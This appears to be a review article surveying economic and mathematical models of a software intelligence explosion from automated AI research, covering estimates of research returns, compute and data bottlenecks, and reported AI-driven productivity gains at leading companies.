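If no round can be shorter than three months, the first four rounds still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so after 3.75 years computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Each later doubling takes three months. At the four-year mark, when speed reaches infinity in the first series, computers are 32 times as fast. After that, their speed grows 16-fold every year, which is ordinary exponential growth with doublings eight times as frequent as at the start.

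Solomonoff's original equations were less tidy. The price of computing power halved every four years at first, and every two years once the artificial community of computer scientists matched the human one. The date of the singularity depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they took about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so cutting the budget a hundredfold made the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

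Ord proves that growth in rounds leads to a singularity if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, with the nth round taking 1/n^1.01, a singularity can occur even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold for computer speeds. The design times have a finite sum if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

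Doubling time cannot replace generation time in this test. In the example with three-month rounds, A doubles many times within each round and the average doubling time falls towards zero, while the generation time stays at three months.

Developers could use some of their gains to shorten rounds. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In the accelerating example above, the pace doubles after every five doublings of A. If a sixth doubling is used to speed up training, the singularity arrives after 4.3 years instead of 3.6. Adding this requirement hardly changed their forecasts, but the requirement assumes that training can keep getting shorter without limit.

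Ord considers that highly unlikely, since some stages of the work will always take a minimum time. He instead describes an explosion in phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace of human research. Growth becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the rounds, then returns to exponential, at a much higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as AI approaches some limit. He considers growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity to be the default outcome of a strong feedback loop, although it seemed an unusual case in continuous models.

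His argument against singularities is convincing, but it is much less reassuring about speed. If each round takes at least three months, the gain in one year cannot be infinite, but it could still be very large, because the theorem places no limit on how much each round adds.

### What is exploding?

In the equation L = C × A, a rising A lets more AI researchers run on the same chips but makes none of them more intelligent, which is why Ord calls the process a labour explosion. There is little mathematics yet for an explosion in intelligence itself.

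Davidson and Houlden partly fill the gap by converting gains in quality into equivalent numbers of copies. If a cleverer model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling. They admit that the conversion is speculative. It also cannot represent an idea that no number of less capable researchers would have had.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without capabilities doing the same, for example if models hit a hard ceiling. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce good performance on tasks that lack such a check.

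### How to read the infinity

Researchers don't take the infinity literally. Ord explains that an equation can describe the early part of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth describes a population only until food runs short. Even perfect software would face limits. The best possible reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other design could do with the same compute.

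A limit can slow progress long before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r drops by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.5, λ is still 0.6 and the ceiling is 33 doublings away, a gain of almost nine-billion-fold. After 11 doublings, r falls to 1 and the growth rate peaks at about two and a half times its starting value, so it never reaches the tenfold rise of the worked example. Davidson and Houlden say that modelling the ceiling this way could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, since returns might hold up until software is close to its limits or collapse much earlier.

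Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. For example, as an AI system's accuracy on a set of tasks rises to 100 per cent, the average time between its mistakes rises to infinity. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

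These models are therefore useful only for the period before the singularity. Solomonoff read his own equations this way. At the spending he thought realistic, they reached infinity in about eleven years, but he concluded only that the artificial scientific community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in that time. He compared the effect to introducing people to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

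## Diminishing returns to AI research

In the models above, progress at a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Nobody has yet observed such a laboratory, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did the work and assume that automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

### How to measure r

The method estimates r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled six times and cumulative research effort doubled four times, r is 1.5.

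Cunningham and colleagues show why this works when progress has been steady. In Jones's equation, growing effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. If the growth rate stays constant, the two effects must cancel out:

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

Therefore r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If progress was speeding up during the period, dividing these growth rates underestimates r.

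The best-known study of diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It documents the pattern that Thorstad described in chips, crops and drugs, but this does not mean that r is low. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research grew eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing power per dollar, but think these may be somewhat too high because chip factories also improved through practice and larger scale.

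Chip progress did not become explosive despite this high r, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them. The chip figures also count all research spending, including equipment. Only the returns to labour matter for a software-driven explosion, and Chan and colleagues point out that these are lower.

### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, applied the method to software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they compared the falling amount of compute needed to train an image-recognition system with the number of people publishing in the field. Their median estimate of r was 1.4. Their central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization technique), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

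The chess estimate is the only one below 1. It has the best data, because ratings record the strength of programs year by year, but the programs studied did not use deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Eth and Davidson therefore give more weight to the computer vision estimate.

Eth and Davidson also made a rough check using algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an r of about 4. They argued that the estimates for AI leave out both improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and the appearance of new abilities. They thought each might double r, but this was a judgement based on little measurement. Their best guess for r was somewhere from 1 to 4.

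Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for three fields, measuring effort by the number of published papers. For language models, they also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Weighting the two by their shares of the research budget gives growth in total input of about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of 0.96.

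| Estimate | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall | Several, with adjustments | None given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.4–2.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
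| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None given |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. For language models, the estimate is 1.9 if research effort is measured by the number of papers, and about half that if it is measured by a leading company's own resources.

Both figures still need to be corrected for fixed compute by multiplying r by labour's share of research input, which Ho and Whitfill put at about one third. If that share stays constant, even the highest central estimate falls to about 0.6. The next section examines how tightly compute would limit the research.

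### What these values would mean for the pace

Chan and colleagues applied Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to a laboratory with no other limits. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. After about 8.5 doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of today's pace, reaching that point takes about a year and a half.

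However, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data are too limited to determine either exponent, though the ratio may be more reliable. If the ratio stays the same, the tenfold rise takes almost two years with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6.

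The calculation could also underestimate how fast AI would progress. It starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when a company first replaces thousands of human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers.

### How much must a better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues approached the question through the AI models that companies already use. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point must speed up research for the acceleration to sustain itself.

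Models gain about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, so one point takes roughly 15 per cent more compute, or an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. The estimate uses an r of 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. At that value, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes 15 per cent more cumulative research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add at least 15 per cent to research effort, or the next point will take longer to reach.

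For comparison, they estimated how much recent models had raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is an average gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

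The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster staff do not speed up the experiments they wait for. Both considerations suggest that the true average was below 9 per cent. But an average over 16 points does not show whether the gain per point rose. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the authors expect the gain per point to keep increasing.

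The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r used to calculate it. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's paper-based value for language models, each point would need to add only 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would exceed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With research inputs still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. The calculation is useful for tracking the loop's strength over time, but it cannot show that the loop is safely below the threshold now.

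### Cheaper systems and more capable systems

All these estimates describe software progress with a single number and assume that enough quantity can make up for any shortage of quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

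Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Improvement on a task that AI can already do therefore counts as a gain in efficiency.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, so the model has a separate r for each, and both must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. Capability gains alone let AI do more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them, so the total amount of artificial labour does not grow.

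Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 by the usual calculation.

Capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks:

1. Since 2023, METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute.
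2. METR also timed people on many of its test tasks. From the spread of those times, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.
3. As the human share shrinks, the same staff can support a larger total amount of research. The size of this effect depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. No direct estimate of this exists, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy.

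The resulting r for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Capability passed the threshold in 85 per cent of the draws, efficiency in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. The 49 per cent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

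The finding that efficiency is the more likely limit is stronger. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. This comparison does not depend on the growth of research staff, one of the less certain inputs, because both returns are divided by the same figure for it. It does depend on the link between time horizons and research tasks, which is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The r for capability is still about 1.4 if either that link or the borrowed one takes its least favourable value, but it drops to about 0.5 if both do, which makes capability the limit.

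METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If messy tasks are harder to automate than well-defined tasks of the same length, the model overstates capability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and never reaches full automation, so it describes the period before a laboratory is fully automated better than the period after.

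### Which way the errors run

The largest disagreement is about how fast efficiency grows. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which individually would give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older neural network designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the scale-dependent changes. It saves a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

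This is a problem for every estimate of r from the past decade, because training runs grew throughout that period. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling efficiency alone leaves it at 10,000, so better algorithms don't raise capability unless compute also grows.

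They reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because researchers expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for different methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The reply is reasonable, but if it is right, we cannot use the historical record to estimate how productive that search would be.

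Growing compute also allowed more experiments. An estimate that counts only people or papers credits them with discoveries that the extra experiments made possible, so it overstates r for labour. More recently, counting only people may also have missed work done by AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than staff numbers, and any given gain in efficiency would then imply a lower r.

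Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out fine-tuning and better tools, as Eth and Davidson pointed out. They may also undervalue the quality of researchers, if one brilliant researcher can do what many mediocre ones cannot. Estimates based on company resources ignore universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r, although ideas from outside the companies may be less useful at the largest scales.

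The choice of which research to count as part of a field can bias estimates of r in either direction. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant research. Whether the choice raises or lowers the estimate of r depends on which group of researchers grew faster.

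The proposed corrections to r are larger than the gap between any central estimate for AI and the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute divides r by three, while Eth and Davidson's two adjustments could multiply it by four. An initial estimate of 1.4 could therefore become 0.5 or 5.6. The existing data make acceleration plausible but are not enough to determine whether r is above 1.

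Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of the same records. For example, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test needs as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organizations could run it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

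In Tadepalli's model, better measurements of how fast efficiency grows would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

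## Bottlenecks: computing power, data, human tasks and time

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs become. Automation would make research labour plentiful. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion word fragments a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to estimate that the chips could run about 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The 20 million would have to share the compute that these researchers use for experiments, and they would still need training data and have to wait for training runs.

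### Can researchers replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is 2 and researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the company uses about 2 per cent more compute per researcher.

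Economists often combine the two inputs in one formula, where E is experiment compute and L is labour. With equal weights, it is:

research input = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The table shows how much the research input grows when a company multiplies its researchers but keeps the same chips.

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1× | 1.8× | 2.9× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
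| 100 times as many | 1× | 2× | 7.5× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000 times as many | 1× | 2× | 32× | 100× | 2,550× |
| Unlimited | 1× | 2× | 512× | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for a fully automated laboratory. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research input is above 1, which is Ho and Whitfill's correction. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so endless acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because even a constant human staff could then produce an explosion.

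Their conditions concern endless growth, but an intelligence explosion in the sense used here only has to compress years of progress into months. A σ of 0.9 rules out endless acceleration but allows a very large speed-up before the ceiling, while a σ of 0.5 allows hardly any speed-up.

### Compute: must experiments grow with the models?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, which gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They measured how much compute per employee rose as labour became more expensive relative to compute.

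In the baseline version, researchers need raw compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58. Labour can then easily replace compute, so a fixed stock of chips would not prevent acceleration. In the alternative version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and the number they can run depends on research compute divided by the training compute of a leading model. The estimated σ is then −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

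The same records support opposite answers because the two versions use different prices. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. One version uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply relative to the price of labour, so companies appear to have replaced labour with compute. The other uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. If companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, they probably could not replace it with labour.

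The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. That would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio does not affect σ if it is the same factor every year, but it does if the true ratio changed over time. The alternative version is especially vulnerable to this, because a constant ratio there means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

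The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when compute prices are calculated differently. The alternative estimate stays near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

It is unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Some methods show their value only in large training runs, as the transformer did. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones. If they could reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

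However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use approaches that depend less on compute, or find improvements that need no experiments.

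### Human tasks: the weakest link

Even with unlimited chips, a company would have to wait for people if AI could not do some necessary part of the research. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the effect of such weak links on economic growth in 2017. The simplest version is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science:

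speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and S is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 50 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8 and the other ten don't change, so the project takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of about 8.5. Making the AI another ten times faster only raises the speed-up to 9.8, and no increase in the AI's speed can raise it above ten. But if the original AI also does half of the remaining ten days' work, the project takes 6.9 days, a speed-up of 14.5. Once AI is fast, automating more tasks helps more than speeding up the automated ones.

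The standard reply is that the share of work left to people will keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model shows what "fast enough" means. As AI takes over tasks, the staff concentrate on the ones that remain. With unlimited AI labour, the most research they can produce, compared with working alone, is:

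(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and people still do a tenth of the tasks, they can support at most ten times as much research. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times as much. Halving people's share to a twentieth would double the limit if σ is zero and multiply it by almost six if σ is 0.61.

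How fast automation must proceed also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the earlier example values (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must reduce the share left to people by at least 17 per cent if σ is 0.61, or 37 per cent if σ is zero. If automation keeps up that rate, progress can keep accelerating even though some human work always remains.

Nobody knows whether automation will keep up that pace. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, held when AI helped most with engineering tasks such as writing code. It separates these from scientific tasks such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which experiments get compute. If AI mastered the engineering tasks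 but stopped improving at the scientific ones, the human share would stop shrinking and the limit would stop rising.

The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where improvements are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of neural network.

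### Data: learning without enough human examples

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text for training language models will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Written examples of some skills are also scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good judgement about what to research. Forethought thinks this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

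Developers have partly overcome the limit on data with synthetic data, which models produce, and with tasks whose results a computer can check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, compares simulated training environments to video games that an AI can play billions of times. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours.

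AI research suits this approach because an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and measure the result. Forethought adds that a software-driven explosion does not need ever more data, since better software achieves the same capabilities with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

It predicts that two other problems will slow progress. The first is data quality. Companies now improve their training data by filtering out poor text and paying experts for demonstrations, but no human can demonstrate skills beyond the human level. AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. The second is that new methods have no existing literature to explain them. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, forum answers and programs. If AI invented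 a replacement, it would have only its own write-ups to learn from, and current models need far more examples than people do.

Forethought argues that these problems would make every round of improvement slower without stopping acceleration. Suppose successive rounds would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each is still shorter than the one before. But this depends on the percentage staying constant. If it rose from 50 to 100 and then 150 as AI moved further from anything people had written about, the rounds would take 18, 18 and about 17 months, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Forethought would be surprised if data limits made an explosion take more than twice as long. It considers compute a more serious obstacle, because if fixed training compute halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would halve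 too.

Data could be a much tighter limit in fields that depend on slow experiments. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and the result may still be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones.

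Forethought expects the rest of the economy to catch up soon after an intelligence explosion, because AI would by then learn from as few examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. That might be enough to learn an existing job, but it would not shorten a clinical trial. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure separately for each field, from cancer treatment to software design.

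### Time: training runs and work that must happen in order

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple spreadsheet model to estimate the delay that long training runs would cause. The simulation starts when a company has just automated its research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one case, every three doublings of software efficiency double the pace of progress. If improvements take effect immediately, the equations reach infinity after five months. If the company has to keep retraining its AI models, this takes ten months when the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months when it lasts 100 days.

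The delay is only around 20 per cent if the company has been shortening its training runs as automation advanced, as Davidson and Houlden assumed. Long runs therefore cause the most delay when automation arrives suddenly. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. They can fine-tune it, give it better tools and instructions, or compress its parameters so that more copies run on the same chips. These changes take much less time than a new training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can improve a model.

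A more general limit is how much research can happen at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

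Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at any given moment. Some calculations have to wait for the results of others, and more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making any one of them faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find, which is harder when they all think alike, as copies of one model tend to. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. The standard equation has no such limit. With a λ of 0.6, about a thousand times as many researchers make progress 64 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast.

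Better tools can raise the ceiling, for example software that coordinates teams of agents or an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as the artificial workforce grows, the usual condition on r still decides whether progress accelerates. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but does not keep raising it. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

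Trammell nevertheless thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training, so replacing human researchers with them could suddenly raise the ceiling a great deal. Nobody has measured that ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when additional agents stop helping.

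### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, argues that the current feedback loop is far too weak for an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology, but not to jump to superintelligence any time soon.

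Naam's case rests mainly on diminishing returns. Of the four limits discussed here, he relies most on compute, arguing that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Better AI may then be needed to prevent a slowdown and produce little acceleration. To a lesser extent he relies on human tasks, arguing that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well.

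Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the one by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses. They estimate that each index point needs to raise research effort by 15 per cent but raises it by only 9 per cent, which makes the loop about 1.6 times too weak. The 9 per cent relies on the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, the same threshold would imply that AI had raised total research effort only 1.25- to 1.6-fold since early 2025. That is possible if staff now write code much faster but wait just as long for their experiments.

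Naam's figure describes the loop while people still do much of the research, so it doesn't measure how strong the loop would be after full automation. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be the next to do so, and that settling the question will take better data. The experts at a workshop held by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same evidence differently.

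## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI now does enough of the research at leading AI companies for people to measure its effect, though no company has fully automated its research. In November 2026, an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the change. Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. People disagree partly because they compare figures that measure different things.

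### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Four measures of AI's contribution to AI research are easy to confuse. AI's share of the code is the fraction of lines written by AI. A task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes a particular task with AI. Labour uplift is the speed-up across a researcher's whole job. The acceleration of AI progress is how much faster models improve than they would without AI's help.

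For example, suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code and cuts coding time to four hours, coding is five times faster, but the week's work still takes 24 hours, so the labour uplift is only about 1.7. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the company has no extra chips, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.3, the square root of 1.7. And if better software supplies half of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress is only about 15 per cent faster.

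The share of code written by AI is the least informative of the four measures. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code.

### What the companies report

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By then, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

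Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the time needed to develop the next model by four years.

The largest gains on individual tasks come from work with a clear measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But the 52-fold gain is in the program's speed, not the speed of research, and it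 depends on how inefficient the program was at the start.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Before June, agents ran for less time than the research staff worked. By August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. These figures measure how much AI the staff used, and an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish much less or much more than a person does in a day.

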